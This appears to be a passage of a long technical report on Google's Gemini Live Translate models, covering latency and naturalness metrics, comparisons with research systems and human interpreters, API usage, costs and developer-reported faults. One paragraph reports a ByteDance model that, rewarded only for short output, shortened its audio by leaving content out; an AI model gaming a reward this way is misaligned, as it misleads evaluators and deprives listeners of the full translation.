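| Source word ends | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | |
| System A starts its counterpart | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 | |
| System A's lag | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| System B starts its counterpart | 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | |
| System B's lag | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

System A has an initial latency of 3.2 seconds and a word-level latency of 2.2 seconds. System B has an initial latency of 1.8 seconds and a word-level latency of 2.5 seconds. B starts 1.4 seconds earlier, but is behind A at the second word and reaches the last word 1.2 seconds later.

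Now suppose System B leaves out the fourth word. A missing word has no starting time, so the average presumably excludes it, and B's word-level latency falls to 2.2 seconds, the same as A's. Omitting difficult words at the end of a sentence can therefore make a system look faster. AutoMQM should penalise the omission, so it is better to read the delay and quality scores together.

If every word has exactly one counterpart, the average also simplifies:

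word-level latency = (average start time of translated words) − (average end time of source words)

It makes no difference to this average which word matches which. In the contract sentence, "yesterday" comes long after "gestern", but "sign" comes very soon after "unterschrieben", and the two balance out. Differences in word order therefore increase the average only when they make the system wait. (Real translations often use two words for one or one for two, so the formula is only approximate for them.)

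Under the formula, a translation also gets a worse result if it takes longer to speak than the original, either because the target language needs more syllables or because the synthetic voice is slower. If a 30-second passage takes 36 seconds in translation, the translation falls another six seconds behind by the end, which adds about three seconds to the average. In a ten-second passage, the same difference in pace would add only one second. Word-level latency therefore depends partly on the length of the test segments, which GeekRadar doesn't give.

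### How far the new model falls behind

Initial latency and word-level latency start from different points, but we can compare them if we assume that the first source word lasts 0.3 seconds and that the first translated word corresponds to it. On those assumptions, the first word lags by 2.9 seconds and the average word by 4.0 seconds in Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, compared with about 1.5 and 4.8 seconds in Gemini 4 Live Translate.

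Both models fall further behind the speaker after they start. The average word lags 1.1 seconds more than the first word in the older model and 3.3 seconds more in the newer one. These averages fit at least two patterns. If the lag grows steadily through a segment, the newer model starts sooner but falls behind the older one about a third of the way in, and its last word lags by about 8 seconds, compared with 5 for the older model. If the lag instead jumps after the first few words and then stays level, the newer model's last word lags by only about 5 seconds.

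The most likely explanation is that the newer model translates what it safely can and then waits longer for context, which would also account for its higher quality score. Google also reports better results for language pairs with very different word order, such as English and Hindi, which should gain most from waiting. Its 2025 test of lookahead showed that a longer wait improved translation between Spanish and English.

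Other explanations fit the same figures. The newer model may use more words or speak more slowly. Or the older model may have skipped more of the difficult words, which would have lowered both its quality score and its measured delay. Some of the apparent slowdown would then come from the newer model translating those words. Google could settle the question by publishing the number of omissions and the length of the translated audio alongside the delays.

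The right balance between delay and accuracy depends on the use. GeekRadar suggests that in a short exchange, hearing a translation begin may be enough to reassure people that the phone is picking up the other speaker. For longer instructions, the listener needs the word that changes the meaning, and starting the translation early doesn't bring that word sooner. Someone listening to a lecture might happily accept a constant five-second lag in return for fewer mistakes.

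### Naturalness

The third measure is how the translated speech sounds. In its June card, Google DeepMind says it checks for choppy or discontinuous audio, unintended artifacts, and voice drift, in which the voice changes during a session. It uses "established speech synthesis quality metrics" but doesn't name them.

Speech researchers mainly use two kinds of these metrics. The first kind is a neural network trained on recordings that people have rated from 1 to 5. It predicts the rating for new audio and is good at detecting clicks, gaps and robotic voices. The second kind turns a stretch of speech into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice, so that software can compare two stretches. Comparing the first minute of a translation with the tenth would reveal voice drift, and comparing the translation with the original speech would measure speaker similarity.

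The launch reports contain no naturalness score for either model, so readers cannot tell whether the successor sounds better than the June model. Faisal reports that Google describes its voice as consistent throughout a session.

Google has published only a list of faults about the June model's voice. According to the June card, the voice may shift after a long pause, change gender, or fail to change when several people speak in quick succession. The August revision repeats the list but leaves out the change of gender. The card gives no reason, so Google may have fixed that problem or just shortened the text.

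These faults appear in long sessions or with several speakers, so a test on separate segments, each with one speaker, would miss most of them however good the metric was. Naturalness is also separate from accuracy. "I signed the contract yesterday" can sound natural when the speaker said the opposite, and a smooth voice may make listeners less likely to suspect a mistake.

### Twelve pairs and thousands of combinations

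Google tested 12 language pairs, about 0.25% of the 4,830 directions that 70 languages allow. The June card says only that the quality tests covered "a variety of language pairs and content types". Users of other combinations have to assume that their languages behave like the tested ones, which is doubtful for languages with little recorded speech to train on. The three pairs that GeekRadar names all include English. Translation from Hindi into Japanese might work well, but the published results don't cover it.

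Even among the 12 tested pairs, results may differ widely from the overall average. If Google divided the segments evenly, each pair had 125. With so few, the margin of error on the quality difference between the two models for a single pair could be as large as 0.12, more than the average improvement of 0.10. The test can therefore show that the newer model is better overall without showing whether it improved for a particular pair, such as German to English.

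The delays are averages too. A model that always lags by five seconds could have the same word-level latency as one that usually lags by three but sometimes by fifteen, and most people would find the second much harder to follow. Google measured the output of the Live API, so a weak mobile connection would add to the delay. GeekRadar also cautions that the test doesn't show that the timing will be the same on every phone or in every room.

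### From segments to conversations

A conversation involves two translations in a row, and this changes which model looks faster. Suppose a tenant finishes a sentence in German and waits for her landlady's answer. The landlady first has to hear the end of the English translation. She replies, and then the tenant has to wait for the German translation of the reply to begin. Apart from the landlady's own thinking time, the tenant's wait is roughly

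wait for a reply ≈ lag of the last word + initial latency of the reply

If the last word lags by the average amount, the wait is 7.2 seconds with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (4.00 + 3.20) and 6.6 seconds with its successor (4.81 + 1.83), so the newer model is slightly quicker. But if the lag grows steadily through each turn, the estimates become 8.3 and 9.9 seconds, and the older model is quicker. Anyone who wants to use the model for conversation would therefore find the lag of the last word useful, but the published results don't include it.

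Either wait is much longer than the pauses people are used to, which causes problems that don't occur in a test on recorded segments. The tenant may think the silence means the landlady hasn't understood, and start repeating herself just as the reply begins. The landlady may answer before she hears the "not" in the translation.

People can also correct mistakes as they talk, which segment scores don't measure. If the landlady hears "I signed the contract yesterday", she may ask for her copy, and they will discover the misunderstanding within a minute. If the model gets the rent wrong, they may not notice. AutoMQM would probably mark one major error in each case.

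Google's evaluation measures the translations themselves, and the reports of it include no test of whether people understand each other. To test that, researchers would have to give pairs of speakers a shared task, such as agreeing on a time to meet or following a route on a map. They could then count how often the pairs succeed and how often they have to repeat themselves, and compare the results with those of pairs who have a human interpreter.

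## Outside tests and comparable research systems

Independent tests of Gemini 3.5 Live Translate with published scores are hard to find and may not exist. *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a journalist's trial. The news site Android Authority turned on a new translation option in the Gemini Live app and used it to translate Hindi into English, with captions on the screen. The article doesn't name the model behind the option, so it may not have been Gemini 3.5 Live Translate.

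Google's launch post also cites "early reviews" in which companies such as CJ ENM and LiveKit praise the translation quality and low delay. These companies are Google's partners, and their statements can't replace a test.

Two studies published since June compare systems of this kind, but neither includes the Google model. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) tests three systems from other developers. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compares five commercial products with human interpreters. Ding considered Google's real-time translation API but excluded it under selection criteria that favoured consumer products over developer tools. She also collected her data in February, before the June model existed. The outside evidence is therefore indirect, and the best of it concerns systems whose developers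 have published more than Google has.

### Hibiki

Hibiki, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai published in 2025, translates French speech into English. Unlike Google's 2025 model, which has a separate encoder and decoder, Hibiki uses a single model that keeps both languages in one sequence. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in the latest slice of French and the English it has just produced, then predicts the next slice of English as 16 audio tokens and one text token. It can use the previous two minutes of speech as context.

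In *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation*, removing the text tokens lowered the BLEU score from 26.6 to 17.1 and raised the average delay from 5 seconds to 14. This makes it more likely that Google kept some kind of text prediction in its later models.

Kyutai set the timing of Hibiki's training examples with MADLAD, a text translation model. For each English word, MADLAD receives the French sentence one word at a time and calculates how probable the English word is, given the French so far and the English words before it. Kyutai then picks the French word that raises the log of this probability the most:

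a(j) = the i that maximises log p(Tⱼ | S₁…Sᵢ, T₁…Tⱼ₋₁) − log p(Tⱼ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁, T₁…Tⱼ₋₁)

S stands for source words and T for translated words. In "Je vais traduire en anglais" ("I will translate into English"), the probability of "into" jumps when "en" arrives, so "into" can't come before "en".

The German contract sentence shows where this rule can go wrong. The probabilities here are invented.

| Last German word received | Probability of "did" after "I" | Probability of "sign" after "I did not" |
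|---|---|---|
| den (the) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Vertrag (contract) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| nicht (not) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| unterschrieben (signed) | 0.90 | 0.95 |

"Did" becomes 30 times more probable at "nicht", so the rule correctly delays it until the negation. But the probability of "sign" rises most at "Vertrag", because people often sign contracts. The rule would match "sign" to a word before the verb, and the model would learn to guess the verb. Kyutai reduces the effect of such errors by making each English word lag at least two seconds behind its matched source word, which would be long enough here for "unterschrieben" to arrive.

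Kyutai then inserts silences into synthetic English speech so that no word comes too early. For a smaller, final set of examples, it uses a speech synthesiser that can delay words or speak faster to catch up.

To check that this was worth the trouble, Kyutai trained other versions with simpler timing and tested them on recordings of about 50 seconds.

| Timing of the training examples | BLEU | Average delay in seconds |
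|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Constant 2-second delay | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Constant 10-second delay | 22.5 | 9.0 |
| Each sentence starts after the source sentence ends | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Separate delay for each word | 26.6 | 5.0 |

In Kyutai's test, a constant two-second delay did badly even between French and English, whose word order is fairly similar. Google's 2025 model used the same delay and worked well enough to ship. The difference may be that Google discarded training pairs whose timing didn't fit, while Kyutai apparently shifted all of them. Kyutai's result still adds to the doubts about using one fixed delay for 70 languages.

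Hibiki also did better than Seamless, a streaming translator from Meta, though it was slower. On the same recordings, Seamless scored 23.9 BLEU with an average delay of 4.2 seconds. For voice similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, Hibiki scored 0.48 and Seamless 0.43.

Kyutai describes Hibiki as the first model to come close to the experience of professional interpretation. The claim rests on a test in which fifteen people rated how each of 30 samples of European Parliament speech sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not rate whether the translations were correct. For naturalness, human interpreters got 4.12, Hibiki 3.73 and Seamless 2.18, and the ratings for audio quality were similar.

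*NaturalFlow* (2026), which builds on Hibiki, reports that Hibiki's word-by-word timing method causes frequent silences and fragmented speech that is tiring to follow.

Hibiki also inherits the limits of the translation model that produced its training targets, as Google's 2025 model probably did. On a set of short clips, Hibiki scored 47.9 BLEU against translations by MADLAD, the model that produced its targets, but only 35.5 against human references.

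Kyutai's follow-up, Hibiki-Zero, doesn't need word-by-word timing data. According to *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data*, it first learns from translation pairs matched only by sentence, which produces good translations but with a long delay. Reinforcement learning then shortens the delay. Hibiki-Zero translates French, Spanish, Portuguese and German into English, and Kyutai adapted it to another language with less than 1,000 hours of speech. A method like this would suit a product with 70 languages much better than one that needs timing data for each language pair, but Google hasn't said whether it uses one.

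### Seed LiveInterpret 2.0

In July 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, which translates speech between Chinese and English. It is probably closer to Gemini 3.5 Live Translate than Hibiki is, because both started from a general-purpose language model. ByteDance added an audio encoder, trained the combined model on nearly 100 billion tokens of speech and text tasks, and fine-tuned it on human-annotated examples.

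Reinforcement learning came last. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025) describes rewards for staying silent until a unit of meaning is complete and then speaking, for translating well, and for not talking much longer than a reference translation. A second stage adds a penalty for falling behind over a whole speech. From Chinese into English, this training cut the time to first output from 4.3 to 2.7 seconds, but the average lag only from 5.8 to 5.2 seconds.

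When ByteDance based the training reward only on the length of the speech, the model made its audio about 35% shorter, partly by leaving things out, and translation quality dropped sharply. Adding a reward for quality fixed this. Any developer training a model to reduce delay has to guard against the same omissions.

ByteDance had professional interpreters judge the system on casual five-minute speeches covering ten subjects. They measured the share of fragments that conveyed the speaker's meaning. For spoken output, a fragment counted only if it also arrived in time, at a comfortable pace and with clear pronunciation.

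| | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Valid fragments, text output | 79.5% | 70.1% |
| Valid fragments, speech output | 67.8% | 64.7% |
| Valid fragments, speech from Meta's SeamlessStreaming | 15.3% | 2.7% |

Seed's score falls by 12 points in one translation direction and 5 in the other when the judges listen to speech instead of reading text. Some translations were presumably correct as text but too late, too fast or too unclear to be useful. A text-only metric, such as Google's AutoMQM, would miss most of these failures.

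ByteDance Seed's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* (2025) describes the system's accuracy as close to that of professional interpreters, at more than 80% for a single speaker. But the published results don't include scores for interpreters working on the same speeches. ByteDance made a stronger claim for the previous version in *Towards Achieving Human Parity on End-to-end Simultaneous Speech Translation via LLM Agent* (2024), though Ding points out that the human level in that paper was a threshold taken from the literature.

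### What happens in a ten-minute talk

Xue, Ouyang and Li, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a test to work on long recordings and on any system that produces speech. They run a speech recogniser on the translated audio, find when each word occurs and match the translated sentences to the source sentences. They can then measure delay and quality for each sentence. A missing sentence gets the lowest possible quality score.

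On German-to-English recordings of about 45 seconds, the most accurate system by xCOMET, an automatic quality score out of 100, was also the slowest.

| System | Average delay in seconds | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hibiki-Zero | 3.3 | 79.5 |
| SeamlessStreaming | 3.8 | 79.0 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 5.9 | 88.6 |

Xue and colleagues then ran SeamlessStreaming and Seed on five English conference talks of about ten minutes each. Both kept falling further behind, except for Seed when it translated into Chinese, mostly because of how long the translations took to say. Chinese sentences were typically 0.5 to 2.5 seconds shorter than the English ones, so Seed could catch up. Japanese sentences ran up to three seconds longer, which added to the delay over the course of a talk.

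The researchers found delays of more than 200 seconds near the end of a talk in Japanese. That is hard to reconcile with their Japanese average of at most 9.4 seconds. The average excludes everything the system says after the talk ends, so it leaves out part of the backlog. The matching may also have gone wrong, since two recognisers misread more than a quarter of the characters in Seed's Japanese speech.

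The same arithmetic applies to Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, but Google's published delays don't show how far it falls behind in a lecture.

### Shared competitions

IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken-language translation, runs a competition that tests simultaneous translation systems on the same data. Under its rules, organisers rank systems by translation quality within set limits on delay. They report delay with and without computing time because entrants use different hardware.

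Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues report that cascaded systems did best in 2025, which is partly why they entered another one in 2026. An end-to-end design therefore does not guarantee a better translation.

The delays from this competition look very short next to those of speaking systems. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) reports a delay of 2.94 seconds on conference talks for the same research group's earlier entry, but that system produced text, and the figure excludes computing time. A system that speaks also has to finish speaking one sentence before it can start the next.

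Another competition, at the 2026 speech conference Interspeech, tested whether translated speech keeps the speaker's intent, such as politeness or doubt, as well as the words. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) report in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* that the best entry was 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale, which is a large gap. Google's three measures of quality, delay and naturalness don't directly cover intent.

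### How interpreters compare

Interpreting researchers call an interpreter's lag the ear-voice span. To measure it, they record the speaker and the interpreter on separate tracks and time the gap between a word or phrase and its translation. ByteDance uses three seconds as a reference value for human interpreters, but it didn't time interpreters on its test speeches. Ding didn't measure delay either, so there is better evidence on how people and machines compare in accuracy than in speed.

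Ding's study is the most detailed of the recent comparisons. Fourteen professional interpreters and 12 advanced students translated two English recordings into Chinese. One was a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and the other was an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Five products, including Microsoft Teams and ByteDance's Doubao, translated the same audio.

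Ding divided each recording into two parts with about 25 key messages each. She and a second experienced interpreter marked the errors. Their error score weights a major error five times as heavily as a minor one, as MQM does, but counts a major error as one point instead of five.

| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error score of the best product | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
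| Interpreters it beat, out of 26 | 22 | 21 | 3 | 10 |

The best product beat most of the interpreters on the prepared speech, but its error score doubled in the interview. Professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1 on the two parts of the interview. The two weakest products did worse than every interpreter on all four parts.

The interpreters and the products also made different kinds of mistakes. In the first part of the interview, the products averaged 12.8 major distortions of meaning and 0.8 major omissions, while the interpreters averaged 4.0 and 3.1. Good interpreters mostly dropped small details, such as items in a list, but weaker ones also dropped main points.

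Four of the five products translated "march" in "that march has just been constant" as the month. When one speaker said "thank you for having me" and the other answered "Not at all", one product merged the two into a sentence that thanked someone for not making the speaker attend in person. No interpreter made either mistake.

Ding argues that a distortion can be worse for a listener than an omission, because the listener gets no hint that anything is wrong. She notes that she didn't test this on listeners.

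The study used only one recording of each kind, so the difference between them could partly come from the speakers or their pace. The interpreters had a live transcript on screen for half of the human translations, although the pattern was the same without it. They learned the topic only on arrival, whereas they would usually prepare for a real conference, so the human scores may be somewhat low.

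Other studies found broadly similar differences between human and machine errors. Ding summarises a Polish–English comparison by Korybski and colleagues in which professionals did better than students, who did better than machines. She also describes an English–Greek study by Ioannidis in which an interpreter made 49 errors, mostly omissions, and an AI system made 28. However, the AI system worked from a written transcript, which is much easier.

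Gemini 3.5 Live Translate may avoid some of the errors in Ding's study because it works directly from audio and doesn't have to translate from a finished transcript. In the second part of the speech, four of the best product's five major errors came from misheard words or misplaced sentence breaks. But in the interview, recognition caused only 18% of that product's major errors, and the rest came from misunderstanding what the speakers meant. I expect the Google model to do worse on casual conversation than on prepared speeches too, but how much worse depends on how well it uses context.

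### Why the figures don't line up

Delays for Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 alone range from 2.3 to 9.4 seconds, depending on the test. ByteDance produced the first three of these figures, and Xue and colleagues produced the others.

| Source speech | Direction | Measure | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute speeches | English to Chinese | First output | 2.3 |
| Single sentences | English to Chinese | Average lag | 2.8 |
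| Five-minute speeches | English to Chinese | Average lag | 4.8 |
| Ten-minute talks | English to Chinese | Average lag | 5.3 |
| Ten-minute talks | English to German | Average lag | 7.9 |
| Ten-minute talks | English to Japanese | Average lag | 9.4 |

ByteDance advertises a latency of two to three seconds, which fits the first two rows, but someone listening to a long speech would experience a delay closer to those in the later rows. Gemini 4 Live Translate has a similar gap between the latency of its first word and that of its average word, so the gap isn't unique to Google.

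The definition of average lag also varies. Most of these papers don't match individual words. They divide the source speech into equal slots, one for each translated word, and measure how late each word is for its slot:

average lag = average of [ dᵢ − (i − 1) × D ÷ n ]

Here dᵢ is the time of the i-th translated word, D is the length of the source speech and n is the number of words in the translation or the reference, whichever is greater. The contract sentence lasts about three seconds and has seven English words, so "sign", the fourth word, is due after 1.3 seconds. The speaker is probably still saying "Vertrag" then, so even a perfect translator would be late.

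*Going Beyond Your Expectations in Latency Metrics for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2025) found extreme waits in IWSLT systems that their average delays did not show, and recommended reporting more than the mean.

Quality scores are also hard to compare. Hibiki's long recordings were of people reading aloud, ByteDance used casual speech, and the German recordings in Xue's test were synthetic. Ding's results suggest that the type of speech alone could double the number of errors. Metrics also differ in which translations they score highly. *Simul-COMET* (2026) adapts a standard metric to translations that follow the source word order, as interpreters' translations often do. For English and Japanese, it agreed better with professional interpreters' ratings than the original metric did.

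The June model's delay can be roughly compared with the others' after an adjustment. Google measures from the end of the source word to the start of the translated word, while Xue and colleagues effectively measure from the start of the source word to the end of the translated word. Their method adds about the length of two words, or perhaps 0.7 seconds, which would raise Google's figure from 4.0 seconds to about 4.7. That would fall between the delays they measured on German-to-English recordings for SeamlessStreaming (3.8 seconds) and Seed (5.9 seconds). The comparison is loose because Google used different recordings and averaged over 12 language pairs.

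There is no similar conversion for accuracy. But Xue and colleagues have published their code, and their method needs only the source audio, a transcript, a reference translation and the translated speech. Anyone with access to the June model through the Live API could test it this way on the same recordings.

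## How developers use the model and what goes wrong

The Live API leaves developers little to configure for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, so a basic translator takes about a page of code. Keeping it running through a long event is harder, and developers on Google's forum have reported missing words, output in the wrong language and delays of more than a minute.

### A session from start to finish

Google's guide for developers gives these steps:

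1. The developer's program opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send data at any time.
2. The program names the model and gives a code for the target language, such as "de" for German. Without a code, the model translates into English. The program can also request transcripts of the source speech, the translation or both. It doesn't name the source language, because the model detects that.
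3. The program sends the speech in slices of 100 milliseconds, without waiting for the speaker to pause.
4. The server sends back pieces of translated audio as the model produces them, along with any transcripts.

The audio is uncompressed. The source speech has 16,000 samples a second and the translation has 24,000, and each sample takes two bytes:

source: 16,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 3,200 bytes per slice

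translation: 24,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 4,800 bytes per 100 milliseconds

Running both audio streams continuously uses about 290 megabytes an hour. Raw WebSocket messages encode the audio as text, which adds another third, so someone on a limited mobile data plan would notice the usage.

Filling a slice of audio before sending it delays its first sample by 100 milliseconds. Google recommends shorter slices of 20 to 40 milliseconds for the Live API in general, according to a forum reply to Lange in *Gemini Live API*. Using them for Live Translate would save at most 80 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the translation starts about three seconds after the speaker does.

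A program that runs in a web browser needs a temporary key, because any visitor could copy the developer's permanent one. Google advises developers to lock the translation settings when they create the key, so that visitors can't change them.

Following the guide didn't always work. In the forum post *Field report*, a team building a translator for church services reports that the second step failed. The guide puts the request for transcripts inside a block of settings called generationConfig, but the server rejected the request there and closed the connection. The request worked once the team moved it outside the block. They reproduced the error on 20 June and 1 July.

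### When the speaker already uses the target language

Each session has one target language, so a call between two people who speak different languages needs two sessions. If a German-speaking tenant calls her English-speaking landlady, one session translates the tenant's speech into English and the other translates the landlady's into German.

If the tenant ends with "Okay, thank you" in English, the English session has nothing to translate. The model stays silent by default, but if the echoTargetLanguage setting is on, it repeats her words in English.

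Echoing should be on if the landlady hears only the app's translated audio, because otherwise she would miss the tenant's thanks. If she also hears the tenant's own voice, echoing should be off so that she doesn't hear the thanks twice, a few seconds apart. Google's cloud documentation recommends turning it off for one-way interpreting. When echoing is on, background noise or music can add artifacts to the repeated speech.

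The echo setting is easy to mistake for a way to mute the translation. One Google AI Studio user who wanted only written translations of a meeting turned echoing off and still heard the translated voice. A reply on Google's developer forum explained that the setting suppresses only speech already in the target language, but didn't offer a way to turn the voice off. Developers who write their own programs can display the transcript without playing the audio, though they presumably still pay for the audio.

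### Why it accepts no instructions, tools or text

Google says in its guide that it restricts the input to audio to keep the delay low. Using tools would also add delay. A voice assistant can pause to search the web, but an interpreter who pauses falls behind because the speaker keeps talking.

A translation model that follows instructions might also follow those in the speech it is translating. If a landlady says "Read me the second page of the contract", the model should translate the request, not try to carry it out. This would be a good reason for the model not to take instructions, though Google doesn't mention it.

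Because of the restriction, developers can't supply a glossary, the spelling of a name or any background. German, for instance, has a formal and an informal word for "you", and developers can't tell the model which one to use between a tenant and her landlady. The church team also asked for a way to control the speed of the translated speech, after finding none in the documentation.

Google DeepMind's August model card lists text as an input, which contradicts the developer guide and the cloud documentation. The card may describe what the model can process, while the other two describe what developers can send through the Live API. Sample code from the reseller Opper includes an instruction to be "a concise voice assistant", probably because Opper reuses one template for many models.

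### What an hour costs

Google's pricing page gives a rate of $3.50 per million tokens of source audio and $21 per million tokens of translated audio. Opper lists the same rates. Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio, so an hour contains 25 × 3,600 = 90,000 tokens in each direction:

source audio: 0.09 × $3.50 = $0.32

translated audio: 0.09 × $21 = $1.89

total: about $2.21

The hourly costs below assume that the translation lasts as long as the original. The two sessions of a two-way call together cost about $4.41 an hour if both run the whole time. A church that offers five languages needs five sessions, which together cost about $11 an hour.

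There is also a free tier, but Google uses content from it to improve its products, which may rule it out for private meetings. Prices could change on 1 January 2027. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that in September Google added rates to its pricing page that take effect on that date, but it doesn't list the models they apply to.

A forum thread, *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview* (Prajapati, 2026), raises the possibility of a far larger bill. Prajapati found that token counts from a captioning app didn't match the usage shown in Google's billing tools. Each server message counted 25 new input tokens, or one second of audio, plus all the tokens already in the session's context. That context grew from 2,407 to more than 3,700 tokens in about 30 seconds.

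A reply, apparently from Google's support staff, explained that Google bills the full context again at every turn. If a "turn" means one of these one-second messages, the source audio for the first hour would come to

25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 3,600) ≈ 162 million tokens

and cost about $567 instead of 32 cents. The pricing page is more believable, since its per-minute price is specific to this model and the reply describes Live API models in general. The thread can't settle the matter, because Prajapati's post still has a placeholder where the two totals should be. The reply itself treats Google's billing console as the final authority, so developers would be wise to run a short paid session and check the charge before a long event.

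### Sessions longer than ten minutes

The input limit in Google's page for the model is 131,072 tokens. At 25 tokens a second, that is enough for

131,072 ÷ 25 ≈ 5,243 seconds

or 87 minutes of source speech. If the translated audio also counts towards the limit, the session reaches it after about 44 minutes. The separate output limit of 65,536 tokens also works out at 44 minutes, so the June model apparently uses far fewer tokens per second than Google's 2025 model, unless Google counts them differently for billing.

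According to Google's *Session management with Live API*, a connection lasts about 10 minutes, and an audio session is limited to 15 minutes unless the developer turns on context compression. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, attributes the 15-minute limit to the 128K-token context window. But at the rate on Google's pricing page, 15 minutes of audio in both directions uses only 45,000 tokens. The limit may date from models that used more tokens per second. Google also may not enforce it strictly. In the forum thread *Gemini Live API - sessions exceeding 15 minute limit without compression?*, a developer using an earlier model describes sessions of 27 and 51 minutes.

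Two settings allow longer sessions:

- Context compression drops the oldest material once the context reaches a chosen size. A session can then continue indefinitely, but the model loses whatever people said near the beginning.
- Session resumption lets the program reconnect and continue the same session. The server warns the program about 60 seconds before it closes a connection. The program then reconnects with a code that the server sent earlier, which stays valid for two hours after the session ends.

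The church team needed both settings because its services last 60 to 90 minutes. With ten-minute connections, a 90-minute service requires eight reconnections. The server rejected both settings on 20 June but accepted them on 2 July, and the team resumed a session. The team asked whether Google now officially supported the settings for the translation model or might withdraw them again. Google's translation guide mentions neither.

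The AI Studio user who wanted written translations needed them for a four-hour meeting. The forum reply said this was technically feasible and recommended a test, but the thread doesn't include a result. The reply also said token limits should not interrupt the session. Four hours of source speech is 360,000 tokens, almost three times the input limit, so this can only work if the system discards older material along the way. At Google's per-minute price, translating the meeting would cost about $8.80.

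### Declared limits and reported faults

Google lists several weaknesses in its developer guide and model cards. They overlap only partly with what developers describe in these forum threads.

| Limit that Google declares | What developers reported |
|---|---|
| The voice may shift after a long pause | The voice changed a few minutes into a ten-minute session |
| The voice may have the wrong gender because of how the speech starts | No case |
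| One voice may continue while several people speak in quick succession | No case |
| Language detection struggles with accents, similar languages and rapid switches | English speech transcribed as German |
| Some background noise may get through | No case |

The church team reported hearing the model's voice change on several dates. It happened within a single connection, so reconnecting can't be the cause. The team doesn't mention a long pause, the only trigger Google gives for a voice shift. Two new sessions with the same recording started with similar voices. The model therefore seems to imitate a speaker consistently at first but doesn't keep the voice steady.

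The team also tried to choose the voice. They requested Kore, one of Google's preset female voices, for a male preacher. On both 10 June and 2 July, the server accepted the setting, but the translation still came out in a male voice. A male voice was right for the preacher, so this isn't the gender error that Google describes. Still, the team would have preferred an error message to a setting that does nothing. Li and Crew advertise more than 2,000 voices in their December announcement of Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate. If the translation model also offers that choice, it may solve this problem.

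None of these developers tested how the model handles noise. Google's guide says the model is designed to filter out noise and music, but Google's cloud documentation warns that loud background chatter and overlapping speakers can make the translation ambiguous.

### English instead of Spanish

In *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview intermittently outputs English instead of configured target language*, a developer spoke English to a session set to Spanish. About half of the utterances came back in English. The post gives four examples:

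| Spoken in English | Language of the output |
|---|---|
| Let's get out of here | Spanish |
| I want to go to the cinema | English, without "cinema" |
| Because | Spanish |
| Oh yes | English |

The same phrase could work in one session and fail in another. The transcript of the source speech was sometimes wrong too, with English transcribed as German.

The request for Spanish had evidently reached the model, because some utterances in the same session came out in Spanish. Also, if the server had ignored the request and used its default, English, the model should have stayed silent, because the developer had turned echoing off.

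Google's developer guide says that errors in language detection should affect only the transcript of the source speech, and that the translation should still be accurate. Google DeepMind's June model card and its August revision list the same weakness but don't say that the translation should still be accurate. The forum post is some evidence against the guide, but it doesn't specify whether the utterances transcribed as German were the ones that came out in English.

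The echo setting may also fail when the model misidentifies a language, because the model has to recognise the target language to stay silent when someone speaks it. In a session that translates into Portuguese, for example, the model might mistake Spanish for Portuguese. It might then stay silent or repeat the Spanish, and the listener would get no translation either way. Google could avoid this by detecting the target language separately from the transcript, but its guide doesn't describe how the model detects it.

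### Missing last words

The most detailed fault report, *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*, comes from a developer building DuoVox, a browser extension that translates video calls. When DuoVox translated other people's English into Portuguese, the audio cut off the last word or two of about 90–95% of sentences. For example, the translation of "My name is Daniel Rodrigues" stopped at "Rodri". The transcript usually contained the whole sentence.

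How much meaning is lost when the end of a sentence is missing depends on the language. In German, "I did not sign the contract yesterday" can be "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben". Without the last two words, which mean "not" and "signed", the listener hears only "I have the contract yesterday".

The developer tried several ways of playing the audio, including playing every piece the server sent, even the silent ones. The words were still missing, and the connection stayed open throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the missing audio never reached the extension.

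It doesn't show that the model is at fault. The other half of DuoVox, which uses the same model to translate the user's Portuguese into English, works reliably. The two halves translate in opposite directions, and one takes its sound from a browser tab while the other uses a microphone. Either difference could matter. Playing the same English recording through both routes, with Portuguese as the target each time, would help separate them.

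Earlier Live API models had similar problems. In *Gemini Live API: token generation suddenly stops*, a developer reports unfinished sentences from two Gemini 2.5 models. The same thing happened in Google AI Studio, so the developer's own code can't be the only cause. The DuoVox developer also points to three open bug reports about other Live models, one with about 40 confirmations. These reports make a shared problem in Google's system plausible, and the missing "cinema" in the Spanish case may be another example of it.

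The 90–95% figure comes from one extension, translating in one direction, in sessions of a few minutes each. People rarely post on a support forum when everything works, so the threads can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. If nine in ten sentences lost their endings for everyone, there would probably be far more complaints. Google has posted no reply or fix in either the thread about missing words or the one about English output.

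### Delays without an error message

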